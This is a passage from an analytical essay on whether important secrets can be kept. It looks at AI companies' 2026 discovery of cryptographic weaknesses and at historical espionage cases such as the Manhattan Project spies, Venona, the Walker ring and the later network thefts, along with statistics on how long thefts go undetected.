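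The government revealed that the discoveries existed but tried to keep their content secret. It could hardly have persuaded anyone to replace working encryption without a warning, but the warning also gave outsiders clues. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects some of their guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, studied which methods the NSA had told operators to remove. He inferred that the companies might have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", a word cryptographers also use for attacks that are far from practical. Soghoian cautioned that these clues might be wrong. If they are right, foreign researchers now know roughly where to look and that AI can find something there.

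Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA had known about the weaknesses for years, and points out that only people with access to classified information can rule this out. If it did know, the AI companies rediscovered a secret that the agency already held, as IBM apparently did in the 1970s.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose discoveries that threaten systems in use. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Soghoian told Reuters more bluntly that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells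 encryption products, but the history of public-key cryptography supports her view.

The joint statement offers some further support, since two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months. But they did not say whether they had found the same ones, and both are American laboratories with models of similar strength, so their discoveries are weaker evidence that a foreign laboratory is about to follow. One of the Reuters sources said that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The companies made their discoveries with unreleased models, so the relevant gap may be longer.

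A pause could still be useful if theft is the more immediate danger. Spies cannot steal attacks that nobody has developed, and a small team gives them fewer people and computers to target. But the pause does not slow foreign researchers who work independently, and it hinders defenders, who gain time to prepare when a friendly laboratory finds a weakness first. The proposed clearances could also bar some non-American cryptographers from seeing their own results.

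How long the findings need to stay secret depends on how quickly people can replace the vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their migration to take several years but now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027. Owners of devices with cryptography built into the hardware will need longer, because they would have to replace the hardware. Migration also cannot protect messages that adversaries have already copied, and the NSA warns that adversaries are now collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later.

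## Secrets believed safe that had already been stolen

During the Second World War the United States hid its atomic bomb project from Germany, Japan and most of Congress. Soviet spies still obtained a description of the plutonium bomb before its first test in July 1945, and Western investigators did not identify the most important spy until 1949. Several later thefts also went undetected for years while the owners kept relying on the stolen secrets. These delays are a reason to be less confident about cases in which a secret seems to have held.

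### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb at guarded sites under strict compartmentation. The historian Alex Wellerstein concludes that this security worked against the Axis powers and against American politicians who might have cut off funding, but failed against the Soviet Union, a wartime ally. Groves later argued that he had been trying to prevent leaks and indiscretions, not to root out disloyal staff. Secrecy also hindered those responsible for catching spies. According to *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), FBI director J. Edgar Hoover allegedly learned of the project only in the spring of 1943, through FBI surveillance of an American Communist official.

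Groves needed the best physicists he could get, and some of them sympathised with the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs was a German Communist who had fled from the Nazis to Britain and joined the project with a British team. Theodore Hall was 19 when he offered his services to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. At least four people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, reported to Moscow. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the project's employees, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material.

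The most valuable item was the design of the plutonium bomb. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of enriched uranium into another. In the plutonium bomb, a shell of explosives squeezes the plutonium inward until a chain reaction starts. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore, and the Soviets' poorer ore was much better suited to making plutonium than enriched uranium. The stolen design therefore helped the Soviets get round the ore shortage. They received it from two spies, which reassured them that the FBI had not planted it.

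The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American bomb on 29 August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that without espionage it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that espionage saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they were given, but he accepts that it removed much uncertainty. *The Korean War* (Hatch and Benson, 2000) calls it inconceivable that the Soviets could have had a bomb by June 1950 without spying, which fits Holloway's dates.

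Holloway's estimate rests on judgement, but it is more plausible than the view that the spying gained the Soviets nothing, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. Moscow also had help from the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that the US government published in August 1945. Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of the problems they had to solve.

In September 1945, Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected and gave the Canadians the first clear warning that Soviet spies had penetrated the project. His information did not lead investigators to Fuchs or Hall. Fuchs had been spying since 1941, but the FBI identified him only in the summer or autumn of 1949, around the time of the Soviet test. He confessed to British interrogators early in 1950. Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and he went free because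 the main evidence against him was too secret to use in court.

### Venona and the reused pads

That evidence came from Soviet telegrams. The intelligence service later known as the KGB had sent them in a cipher that should have been unbreakable, and its officers were still relying on that cipher after codebreakers had begun to break it.

A Soviet clerk looked up each word in a codebook and wrote down a four-digit number. He then added random digits from a one-time pad, a booklet that only the sender and receiver were supposed to have. He added each pair of digits separately, without carrying, so the code number 3172 and the pad digits 6409 gave 9571. As long as nobody uses a page of the pad twice, an eavesdropper learns nothing from the result, because every code number is equally likely to produce it.

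Now suppose another clerk uses the same pad digits to encipher 5840. He sends 1249. An eavesdropper who subtracts one enciphered group from the other, digit by digit and without borrowing, gets

9571 − 1249 = 8332 = 3172 − 5840.

The pad has canceled out, much as the key cancels out of the differences in an attack on DES. If the eavesdropper guesses one code number correctly, he can work out the other. He still has to rebuild the codebook to learn what the numbers mean.

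In early 1942, the Soviet printing centre made duplicates of more than 35,000 pad pages. The reason is unknown, but the pressure of the war, with German armies near Moscow, probably contributed. The centre spread the copies among different pads, so the users did not notice (Hatch, 2022, *Venona*). American army codebreakers at Arlington Hall in Virginia began studying stored Soviet telegrams in February 1943, and that autumn Lieutenant Richard Hallock found signs of the duplication. Meredith Gardner later reconstructed a KGB codebook he had never seen. In December 1946 he read a two-year-old message that listed leading scientists on the atomic project.

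In the work later code-named Venona, analysts translated all or part of about 3,000 messages. Their success depended on how many duplicate pages the Soviets had used. According to NSA's *Venona Story*, they could read 49 per cent of the messages that the KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, but only 15 per cent of those from 1943 and 1.8 per cent of those from 1942. They never read any in real time. The Americans had collected encrypted traffic before they knew how to read it, as the NSA now fears its own adversaries are doing.

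### How Moscow learned of Venona

The Americans kept their success secret, but Soviet spies soon learned of it. In 1944 a White House aide apparently told Soviet contacts that the United States was about to break a Soviet code. That May, perhaps in response to this warning, the KGB changed how its telegrams indicated the starting point in the pad, but the change made Arlington Hall's work easier.

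More serious leaks followed. William Weisband, a Russian speaker who had worked for the KGB since the 1930s, joined Arlington Hall's Russian section in 1945. His job as a language adviser let him go from desk to desk, and Gardner remembered Weisband watching him extract the list of atomic scientists. In autumn 1949 Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who also spied for Moscow, arrived in Washington as a liaison officer and began receiving Venona translations as part of his duties. Because of compartmentation, the CIA, whose officers could have used the translations, did not receive any until 1953, years after Philby did.

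Moscow could not recover the telegrams that the Americans had already copied, but it could warn some of its agents. In October 1949 it began telling people who had dealt with Fuchs that they might have to flee. It could also protect current messages. By 1948 the Americans were reading the ciphers of the Soviet armed forces, police and industry, but during that year they lost access to all of them. Hatch and Benson attribute this to Weisband and call it perhaps the most significant intelligence loss in American history.

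Decrypted Venona messages helped the FBI find Jones Orin York, an aircraft worker, who said in 1950 that Weisband had once been his KGB handler. The codebreaking agency suspended Weisband that May. The government never charged him with spying, but he served a year in prison for failing to appear before a grand jury. *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History* notes that American officials would not comment publicly on the case for nearly fifty years.

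The public got a hint in 1948, when newspapers reported that Elizabeth Bentley, a former Soviet agent, had told a grand jury about the White House aide's warning. The government released the first translations in July 1995, more than 45 years after Moscow knew what the Americans could read. Benson and Warner think that officials in the early 1950s, with a war in Korea, were reluctant to concede any advantage in codebreaking, even one Moscow already knew about. But the secrecy kept the best evidence about Soviet espionage out of trials and public debate, so Americans argued for decades over who had been a spy.

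### The Walker ring

In October 1967 John Walker, a watch officer at the US Navy's Atlantic submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, was losing money on a bar. He photocopied the next month's settings for the KL-47 cipher machine, drove to Washington and walked into the Soviet embassy. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), the KGB's station chief, Boris Solomatin, compared the document's markings with those on NSA papers from another spy and decided it was genuine.

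The navy relied on its machines, keys and people to keep its messages secret. NSA experts considered the machines safe from codebreakers, and Captain Esmond Smith of the US Navy thought they were probably right (Smith, *Ultra and the Walker Case*, 1997, first published 1989). But anyone with a machine and the right key list could read the messages. In January 1968, Walker supplied keys for a newer machine, the KW-7. Later that month, North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* with a KW-7 on board, and its forces soon flew cargo to Moscow that probably came from the ship.

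Walker had passed a psychological evaluation for work with nuclear weapons, and his performance reports were excellent. When his security clearance came up for renewal, he forged the paperwork. He retired from the navy in 1976 and ran the ring from outside. His main source was Jerry Whitworth, a friend in naval communications. His brother Arthur and, from 1983, his son Michael also supplied documents.

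Copying a key list leaves the original in the safe. *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) reproduces the summary of a thesis by Laura Heath, an army major, on one of the navy systems that Walker betrayed. Heath found that far too many people had access to the keys and that the navy's audits could not, even in theory, have detected illicit copying.

The KGB protected Walker much as the British had protected Ultra. Only a handful of its officers knew about him. The KGB limited him to about two deliveries a year, refused when he offered more, and objected when he recruited Whitworth. Solomatin said Moscow gave North Vietnam little of the intelligence, and only in general terms, to avoid exposing Walker. Solomatin's deputy, Oleg Kalugin, thought the North Vietnamese had benefited.

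Some Americans noticed that Soviet intelligence ships kept turning up in the right place at the right time to watch exercises and weapons tests. Smith reports that Rich Haver, a senior naval intelligence analyst, sometimes wondered from the early 1970s whether the navy's communications were secure, but had no proof. Investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable movements. German officers had explained away similar coincidences by blaming radar and traitors, and in both cases the organisation responsible for the ciphers was poorly placed to question them. Even a correct suspicion might have achieved little, because Walker and Whitworth could have sold any new keys for as long as they had access to them.

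Walker's former wife, Barbara, learned of his spying about a year after it began, and told the FBI in November 1984. The agent who interviewed her thought that drink and resentment might explain her story, and recommended no further action. A supervisor found the report a month later during a routine check of inactive files and sent it to Norfolk. Walker had been spying for more than 17 years when FBI agents arrested him on 20 May 1985, after he had left 127 secret documents at a collection point.

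A month after the arrest, the head of the navy, Admiral James Watkins, said the damage was under control. Soon afterwards a KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, told the FBI that the KGB had used Walker's material to decipher more than a million messages. Smith thinks many were months old when the Soviets read them, so Moscow learned more from them about American technology and methods than about where ships were at a given moment. In a war, the Soviets could have done much greater harm with current keys.

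### A cable tap and a satellite manual

In the 1970s American submarines attached recording devices to a Soviet military cable on the bed of the Sea of Okhotsk, in an operation called Ivy Bells. The tap was safe only as long as the Soviets did not look for it. Ronald Pelton, an analyst who was in debt when he left the NSA, knew roughly where it was. On 14 January 1980 he entered the Soviet embassy in Washington and sold the secret for $5,000, and the Soviets later paid him another $30,000, according to The National Interest's *The USS Halibut Conducted One of the Greatest Spy Ops*. He brought no documents and gave the information from memory.

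The Americans found out in 1981 that the tap was gone but did not know who had betrayed it. The FBI had a recording of Pelton's telephone call to the embassy but could not identify the voice. In the summer of 1985, investigators identified the caller using information from Yurchenko. When FBI agents questioned Pelton that November, he marked the tap's position on a map, though inaccurately, and they arrested him after he admitted that he had harmed the United States. The National Interest suggests that the Soviets may have sent false information through the cable before they removed the tap.

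*Pelton's 'Top-Secret' Intelligence Not So Secret*, a press report from the time of his prosecution, points out that parts of the submarine programme had appeared in the news years earlier. Moscow could therefore have known that American submarines spied in its waters. Pelton's information was more valuable because it identified the cable for the Soviets to examine.

William Kampiles held a junior job in the CIA's operations centre for less than a year. When he resigned in late 1977, he took a secret manual for the KH-11, a satellite that sent its pictures down by radio. The KH-11 didn't drop film capsules as Corona had, so Soviet observers had less reason to recognise it as a photographic satellite. In early 1978 Kampiles sold the manual to a Soviet military intelligence officer in Athens for $3,000.

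The CIA did not notice that its copy was missing. Kampiles told a former colleague that he had been in touch with the Soviets, apparently hoping the agency would take him back as a double agent. He confessed to the FBI that August. At his trial the government had to admit that more than a dozen other copies were unaccounted for. If he had kept quiet, the CIA might have gone on believing that the Soviets knew little about the satellite.

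### Thefts over computer networks

Later thieves did not need a person inside the building. Many companies worked on the F-35, an American stealth fighter that cost more than $50 billion to develop. In a 2024 talk, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic, described how Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure suppliers and used that access to reach others. In April 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the aircraft's design and electronics. The intruders had encrypted the data as they removed it, so investigators could not tell exactly what was taken. The most sensitive material was on computers not connected to the internet.

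Hackers stole about 22 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, relationships and foreign contacts. The office discovered intruders in its network in March 2014, watched them for two months and then shut them out. But another intruder had entered that May with a contractor's login, and the office did not notice. The hackers copied the clearance files that summer, and the office discovered the breach only in April 2015.

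The theft also exposed CIA officers whose files were not stolen. According to Ladish, the CIA kept its staff records in a separate database, but some of its officers abroad posed as State Department diplomats. Real diplomats should have had clearance files in the stolen data, so a diplomat without one was likely to be a spy, and the United States had to withdraw officers from several countries.

Walker betrayed the US Navy by photographing its secrets, but the Navy was also losing secrets through its networks. *Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (Bayer, O'Connor et al., 2019) examined the Navy's defences after it had lost significant amounts of data.

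### How the owners found out

Detection lag, the time between a theft and its discovery by the owner, varied from months to nearly two decades:

| Secret | Theft began | Owner learned of it | Lag | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (Fuchs) | 1941 | 1949 | About 8 years | Decrypted Soviet telegrams |
| Codebreaking at Arlington Hall (Weisband) | 1945 | 1950 | About 5 years | A spy he had once handled |
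| US Navy cipher keys (Walker) | October 1967 | Early 1985 | About 17 years | His former wife |
| KH-11 manual (Kampiles) | Early 1978 | August 1978 | About 6 months | His own account |
| Ivy Bells (Pelton) | January 1980 | Summer 1985 | About 5½ years | A KGB defector |
| Security-clearance files | May 2014 | April 2015 | About 11 months | Checks on the network |

The owner's security system found the theft only in the last case. The other discoveries depended on someone talking or on American codebreakers reading the thief's messages. If Barbara Walker had kept quiet, or if the Soviet printers had not duplicated any pad pages, some of these secrets might still look safe.

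The lags in these cases are probably shorter than those of thefts in general, because a lag can be measured only after the theft is discovered. This bias is greatest for recent thefts. If a theft that began in 2012 has the same lag as Walker's, the secret's owner won't find out until 2029. So the short lag in the personnel-office case is weak evidence that owners now discover network thefts quickly.

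### Two biases in the record

A successful theft can stay hidden because the owner never notices it, or because the owner notices and says nothing. American officials knew about Hall and Weisband for more than forty years before they told the public, and Britain kept John Cairncross's confession secret too. Ladish compared leaked lists of the NSA's own targets with the intrusions that victims had announced, and found that most of the targets had never become publicly known. If other capable states work in the same way, the known network thefts are a small part of the total. In 2024, Ladish also guessed that states had already stolen AI model weights, and the lack of a publicly confirmed case is only weak evidence against it.

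The opposite bias comes from secrets that are still safe, because their owners have no reason to announce them. A codebreaking method that an agency has used for thirty years without a leak would be an excellent example of a lasting secret, but historians can't count it.

An invented example shows the size of the first problem. Suppose that spies steal 40 of 100 secrets, and that half the thefts come to light within ten years. After ten years the public knows of 20 thefts. The other 80 secrets look clean, but spies have stolen 20 of them, so a secret that looks clean has a 25 per cent chance of having been stolen. More generally, if spies steal a share p of all secrets and a share f of the thefts comes to light, the chance that a clean-looking secret has been stolen is

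p(1 − f) ÷ (1 − pf).

Ten years without bad news therefore reduces the chance of theft from 40 per cent to 25. If 90 per cent of thefts came to light, it would fall to about 6 per cent. If only 10 per cent did, it would fall to 37.5 per cent, and the lack of bad news would be almost no evidence that the secret was safe.

To add the second bias to the same example, suppose that the owners declassify a quarter of the 80 secrets that look clean, chosen without regard to whether spies have stolen them. A historian can then study 20 known thefts and 20 apparent successes. Spies seem to have stolen half of all secrets, although the true figure is 40 per cent. Yet five of the 20 apparent successes are undiscovered thefts. The historian therefore overestimates how often secrets are stolen, while still being too confident about the ones that seem to have held. With different numbers, the historian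 could underestimate the overall rate instead.

### Which of the successes have support from the other side

Opened archives and defectors increase the share of thefts that become known. If a theft would very probably appear in an adversary's files and none does, we have good reason to think the secret was not stolen.

The secret that the British had broken Enigma has the best evidence of this kind, because records of the German inquiries survive. Smith adds that Admiral Dönitz still did not know after the war that the British had been reading his messages. But this evidence covers only Germany, and the KGB's files on Cairncross show that the Soviet Union did learn the secret.

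The evidence on stealth aircraft is incomplete. Nothing published from the Farewell papers shows that Moscow obtained the design of the F-117 or the B-2. But Vetrov, who supplied the papers, stopped spying in 1982, early in both programs, and he could not have seen everything that Soviet military intelligence collected.

Crypto AG's customers kept buying its rigged machines, which is good evidence that most of them did not know about the rigging. The Soviet Union and China were never customers, so there is no comparable evidence about whether they knew.

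No known Soviet record or defector confirms that the details of Corona's cameras stayed secret. There is a specific reason to doubt that they did: a junior employee took the manual for the KH-11, a more advanced satellite, and the CIA did not notice it was gone. There is also no such confirmation for differential cryptanalysis or GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography.

Defectors' silence about a theft is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because spy agencies limit which of their own officers know about their successes. Yurchenko could tell the FBI about Walker only because the KGB had briefed him so that he could investigate how the Americans caught Walker. If Walker had not already been arrested, Yurchenko might have defected without knowing that the spy ring existed.

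Archives have gaps too. In 1992 Vasili Mitrokhin, a retired KGB archivist, brought Britain a large collection of notes he had copied from the service's files. They helped expose Melita Norwood, a British secretary who had given Moscow documents on atomic research in the 1940s, and the public learned about her only in 1999. But Mitrokhin's notes cover the KGB, and Kampiles sold his manual to military intelligence, a separate service whose archives remain closed. A similar sale of Corona's secrets could therefore have left no trace in the records historians have seen.

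## What separated the secrets that held from those that did not

Some results are uncertain because the archives have gaps, but the same five questions apply to every case. The table omits the weaknesses that AI companies found in 2026 because it is too early to know who else has found them.

| Secret and adversary | Did it try? | At stake | Secrecy needed | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
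| Breaking of Enigma: Germany | Several inquiries, no known spy inside | Existence and method | Until 1945 | German inquiry records | Held |
| Breaking of Enigma and Tunny: Soviet Union | Spy inside | Existence and decrypts | Into the Cold War | Confession, KGB files | Lost |
| Corona's cameras: Soviet Union | Unknown | Content | About 12 years | No known theft | Unknown |
| Stealth design: Soviet Union | Contractors were targets | Content | Decades | Farewell papers, combat in 1991 | Apparently held |
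| Differential cryptanalysis: Soviet Union | Unknown | Content | Indefinitely | None from Moscow | Unknown |
| Differential cryptanalysis: academics | A few, then many | Content | Indefinitely | Publication in 1990 | Held about 16 years |
| Public-key cryptography: academics | Own research | Existence and method | Indefinitely | Publication in 1976–77 | Rediscovered within about 6 years |
| Crypto AG's rigged machines: customers | Suspicions, one arrest | Existence | While customers bought | Customers kept buying | Mostly held for decades |
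| Dual_EC trapdoor: users | Outside analysis | Existence and the number d | While in use | Published analysis, leaked memos | Existence lost, number not public |
| Atomic bomb: Soviet Union | Several spies | Content | As long as possible | Decrypted telegrams, confession | Lost |
| Venona: Soviet Union | Several spies | Existence | While agents were at large | Decrypts, changed ciphers | Lost |
| US Navy cipher keys: Soviet Union | Bought from a volunteer | Content | Until messages went stale | Arrests, defector | Lost |
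| Ivy Bells: Soviet Union | Bought from a volunteer | Existence and place | While the tap ran | Defector, admission | Lost |
| KH-11 manual: Soviet Union | Bought from a volunteer | Content | The satellite's service life | Confession | Lost |
| F-35 design: China | Network intrusion | Content | Decades | Reported intrusions | Partly lost |
| US clearance files: China | Network intrusion | Content | Whole careers | Network checks | Lost |

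The owners kept, or apparently kept, the secret in four of these sixteen contests and lost all or part of it in nine. The other three results are unknown or mixed.

Three of the losses required little determination from the Soviet Union, because Walker, Pelton and Kampiles all approached Soviet officials themselves. The Soviets only had to recognise the value of what they were offered and pay for it. The owner of a secret therefore has to guard against its own staff even when no state is making a special effort to steal it.

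The column on effort is biased because we often know that a state tried to steal a secret only because somebody discovered the theft. Failed attempts leave less evidence, so espionage looks more successful than it is.

### Testing eight conditions

Even in a hand-picked sample, a single secret that failed despite meeting a condition shows that the condition did not guarantee survival, and a single secret that held without meeting it shows that survival did not require it.

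| Condition | Success that had it | Failure that had it | Success that lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people hold the whole secret | Crypto AG | Tunny | The bare fact that Britain read Enigma |
| Adversary does not know what to look for | Differential cryptanalysis | KH-11 manual | Stealth |
| Adversary is convinced it is safe | Enigma | Ivy Bells | Stealth |
| Content is hard to use once taken | Stealth | Atomic bomb | Differential cryptanalysis |
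| Secrecy matters only briefly | Enigma | US Navy cipher keys | Crypto AG |
| Loyalty and legal penalties | Enigma | Atomic bomb | Crypto AG, most of whose staff owed the CIA nothing |
| No networked copies | Enigma | US Navy cipher keys | None in this sample |
| Believable cover story | Enigma | CIA officers posing as diplomats | Differential cryptanalysis |

None of the eight conditions guaranteed that a secret would survive, and only one, the absence of networked copies, was present in every success. That is weaker evidence for keeping secrets off networks than it seems, because most of the successes date from before computer networks were common. The F-35 allows a comparison within one project. Intruders copied data from connected computers, but apparently not the most sensitive material, which was kept offline.

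German confidence in Enigma helped keep the Allies' success in breaking it secret for years, but similar Soviet confidence did not save Ivy Bells, the American tap on a Soviet undersea cable. According to Hackler, in *The Press and National Security Secrets*, the Soviets did not use their best codes on the cable because they had the means to detect anything touching it, found nothing and assumed it was safe. German inquiries likewise kept concluding that Enigma was secure, a mistake Ratcliff attributes more to the failure of a whole intelligence system than to any flaw in the machine.

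The secrets differed in how easily the adversary could check warnings about them. Pelton told the Soviets roughly where to look, whereas Germany and Crypto AG's customers mostly heard accusations they could not check. These cases suggest that a confident adversary can dismiss a vague warning for years but will act on one it can easily verify.

Secrets that were useful only briefly were safer only if the thief could not come back. Each of the navy's key lists soon expired, but Walker had access to the next one. Britain needed to keep Germany ignorant only until the war was over, but a convincing leak before then could have ended the advantage.

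Cover stories worked better for operations than for places. Sigint Historian's *Security at Bletchley Park* (2022), a post on a signals intelligence history blog, says British intelligence claimed that the site worked on London's air defence. The first staff included historians and professors of modern languages, who could hardly have answered questions about air defence, and nobody told them the cover story until after they had moved in. According to the post, such stories probably made local people more curious. The reconnaissance flights over Mediterranean convoys were more convincing because the crews could see the aircraft.

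Strong physical security did not separate the two groups either. The Manhattan Project had guarded sites and still lost the bomb's secrets, while Bletchley Park's fence was unlit and nobody patrolled it at night. During a 1943 exercise, members of the Home Guard, Britain's volunteer defence force, removed a section of the fence with a spanner and attacked the defenders from behind. Staff waved their passes at the guards as they walked in, and some locked cupboards could be opened far enough to reach inside.

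### How much one person could carry away

Britain trusted thousands of people with the secret that it had broken Enigma, and they kept it from Germany. A ring of four led by Walker betrayed the US Navy's keys, but the navy had trusted many more people with them. Comparing the thousands with the four therefore doesn't show that a large group can keep a secret as well as a small one, because the four were only the thieves, not everyone the navy trusted.

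A better comparison is the number of people who could each have given an enemy something useful. Sigint Historian's *Personnel Security at Bletchley Park* (2022) guesses that at most 15 per cent of the staff worked on intercepted material and that perhaps 2 per cent created or handled the finished intelligence. The rest ran the site, kept track of enemy radio networks or did other supporting work.

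If each person has an independent chance p of being a spy, the chance that a group of n people contains none is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Taylor and Snow (2010) put the share of people with access to classified information who ever commit treason at less than 1 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a group of 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of containing no spy, and a group of 200 has a 99.8 per cent chance. Known Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of Manhattan Project employees. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the group of 10,000 would almost certainly contain a spy, but the group of 200 would still have an 82 per cent chance of containing none.

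The formula underestimates the risk of a leak from the small group, because spies do not end up in jobs at random. MI5 files released in 2025 show that Cairncross's Soviet controller had encouraged him to join the codebreakers or the foreign intelligence service, according to Sigint Historian's *More Detail on Cairncross at Bletchley Park* (2025). He reached Hut 3, which handled the finished reports. According to the same post, other Soviet sympathisers probably worked at Bletchley Park, but without access to those reports they could have passed on little that was intelligible.

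Even Cairncross's documents may have been less useful than their number suggests. Sigint Historian points out that each decrypt usually held only a tiny piece of information and reached Moscow days or weeks late. It rates their value at Kursk lower than the U.S. Department of Defense does, and calls the idea that they enabled the Soviet victory there "risible". Cairncross himself first told MI5 that his material had been decisive at Kharkov. But he could also tell Moscow that Britain was using machines to help break high-grade German ciphers, which was easy to remember and pass on.

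Compartmentation therefore protected the details of Ultra better than its existence. It could protect the navy's keys even less, because an operator must have a complete key list to use the machine, and a spy needs only that list.

*Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004) describes a distinction American classifiers make between subjective and objective secrets, which helps explain this difference. Subjective secrets, such as the navy's key lists, are short, easy to understand, arbitrary, changeable and soon out of date. Objective secrets are spread over much technical material, take training to understand and stay true for a long time. Outsiders can work them out if they ask the right question.

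A short secret is easy to steal, and a secret that follows from nature or mathematics can be rediscovered. Nobody could have deduced next month's navy keys, but Walker could photocopy them. Academics could derive GCHQ's public-key cryptography without stealing it. Stealth was better protected on both counts, because the whole design was too large for one person to know, and a rival who understood the theory still had to work out how to build the aircraft. These are only tendencies, however. Differential cryptanalysis was both short and discoverable, yet it stayed out of academic journals for about sixteen years.

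### Which adversary an insider would help

Loyalty worked well against careless talk. From 1942 Bletchley Park gave every recruit a security lecture and a declaration to sign and return. The declaration suggested how to answer ordinary questions from acquaintances. The security officer, Henry Hayward, treated a late return as a clue to the recruit's reliability. He also occasionally had letters in the area opened for about a week at a time. Sigint Historian reports that the censors found some indiscretions but no serious breach.

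These measures could not stop someone who was willing to lie. Cairncross confessed in 1964 that he had spied for the Soviet Union from 1936 to 1951 (Markson, 2025, *The civil servant who spied for the Soviet Union for 15 years*), so he was already a spy when he joined Bletchley Park and promised to keep its secrets.

The caution of Cairncross's colleagues offered some protection. In 1949 he took Henry Dryden of GCHQ to lunch and asked whether the agency was as successful with Soviet ciphers as it had been with German ones. Dryden mumbled something about one-time pads and tried to suggest that nobody could make progress. But an unnamed codebreaker whom Cairncross had pestered during the war admitted in 1967 to having probably been indiscreet.

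Ideology mattered partly because it drew spies towards one adversary and away from another. MK Heritage, a local-history site, says without giving a source that British foreign intelligence considered anyone who was not pro-German acceptable during the war. Such a rule would help explain why Ultra stayed secret from Germany but not from the Soviet Union. When MI5 asked Cairncross who at Bletchley Park had been pro-Russian, he answered that everyone had been, because of the war. Sympathy for an ally did not make someone a spy, but it attracted much less notice than sympathy for the Nazis.

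Spies who want money may sell to anyone who pays, so a secret's owner cannot find them by looking for sympathy with a particular country. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, grouped 209 known American offenders by when they began. Money was the only or main motive for 44 per cent of those who began between 1947 and 1979, 63 per cent of those who began in the 1980s and 37 per cent of those who began later. Divided loyalties, meaning a stronger commitment to another country or cause, were the only or main motive for 22, 18 and 35 per cent in the same three groups.

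The popular contrast between ideological spies in the 1940s and greedy ones in the 1980s is roughly right but oversimplified. The atomic spies fall outside Herbig's data, which start in 1947. Walker's arrest helped give the 1980s their reputation, but he began spying in 1967 and so belongs to Herbig's earliest group. Taylor and Snow thought money was becoming more important and ideology less so, but divided loyalties became a more common motive again after 1990. Herbig attributes this partly to closer ties between countries and partly to a broader definition of espionage that includes leaks and export-control offences.

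Insiders' motives do not distinguish the secrets that held from those that did not. Fuchs gave away the bomb out of conviction, and Walker sold cipher keys for cash. Cavanagh also wanted money, but the FBI met him before any Soviet officer did. Any volunteer has to find a recipient, and this can be the owner's best chance to catch them. Of the Americans in Herbig's study who began spying after 1990, 60 per cent were volunteers, who most commonly started by contacting a foreign embassy. Investigators intercepted a quarter of all those who began after 1990 before they could pass anything on.

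### Keeping a rival ignorant and slowing a rival down

Ultra and the Crypto AG operation depended on keeping the adversary ignorant, so one convincing report could have ended either. Secrecy about stealth aircraft only had to slow a rival who already knew they existed, and a single stolen document would not have ended the American lead.

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states weigh the political benefit of showing a secret capability against the military benefit of hiding it. States are more likely to reveal a capability that others could duplicate when they doubt that the adversary could counter it. Such doubt fits the Pentagon's announcement of stealth in 1980, and the risk of a countermeasure helps explain Britain's wartime silence about Enigma.

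Owners probably take the most care of secrets that a single leak would destroy, which makes it harder to judge what precautions achieve. If these fragile secrets are lost more often despite the extra care, heavy protection could look useless even when it helps.

Where secrecy only delayed imitation, much of the delay came from how hard the technology was to manufacture. Westwick notes that the design principles of nuclear weapons are now well known, yet manufacturing problems have kept many countries from building them. The United States found that even a very quiet submarine design would produce a noisy submarine if the shipyard's quality control was poor. The American lead in stealth also lasted partly because of manufacturing. By 2001 the principles of stealth were widely understood, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but rivals still had no comparable aircraft.

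A rival's lack of interest can also protect a technology. The defence website War on the Rocks recounts that Ufimtsev's institute tried applying his theory to aeroplanes, but the Soviet military was not interested. The years the Soviets lost as a result should not be credited to American secrecy.

A secret can also send a rival's research in the wrong direction. Before the United States entered the Second World War, nuclear scientists agreed to stop publishing on fission. To sustain a chain reaction, an early reactor needed a material that slowed neutrons. Galison credits the agreement with keeping German scientists struggling with heavy water throughout the war, when graphite was far more useful. If he is right, secrecy delayed Germany's atomic research while the Soviet Union was stealing the bomb's design.

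### What sixteen chosen contests can show

Sixteen contests are enough to disprove simple rules but too few to measure how much any condition helps, because eight conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 256 ways. The secret that the Allies had broken Enigma had at least six of the eight conditions in its favor against Germany, so its survival does not show which ones mattered.

Even a clear pattern in so few cases could be luck. Suppose that six of ten secrets held, and that five of the ten had a good cover story. If cover stories made no difference, at least four of those five secrets would still have held about 26 per cent of the time:

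(50 + 5) ÷ 210 ≈ 0.26.

There are 210 ways to choose which six of the ten secrets held, and 55 of them include at least four of the five secrets with a cover story.

The sixteen contests are not independent either. Enigma and differential cryptanalysis each appear twice, and the same defector helped expose both Pelton and the damage Walker had done. The Soviet Union was the adversary in nine of the contests, and a different adversary might have had other strengths.

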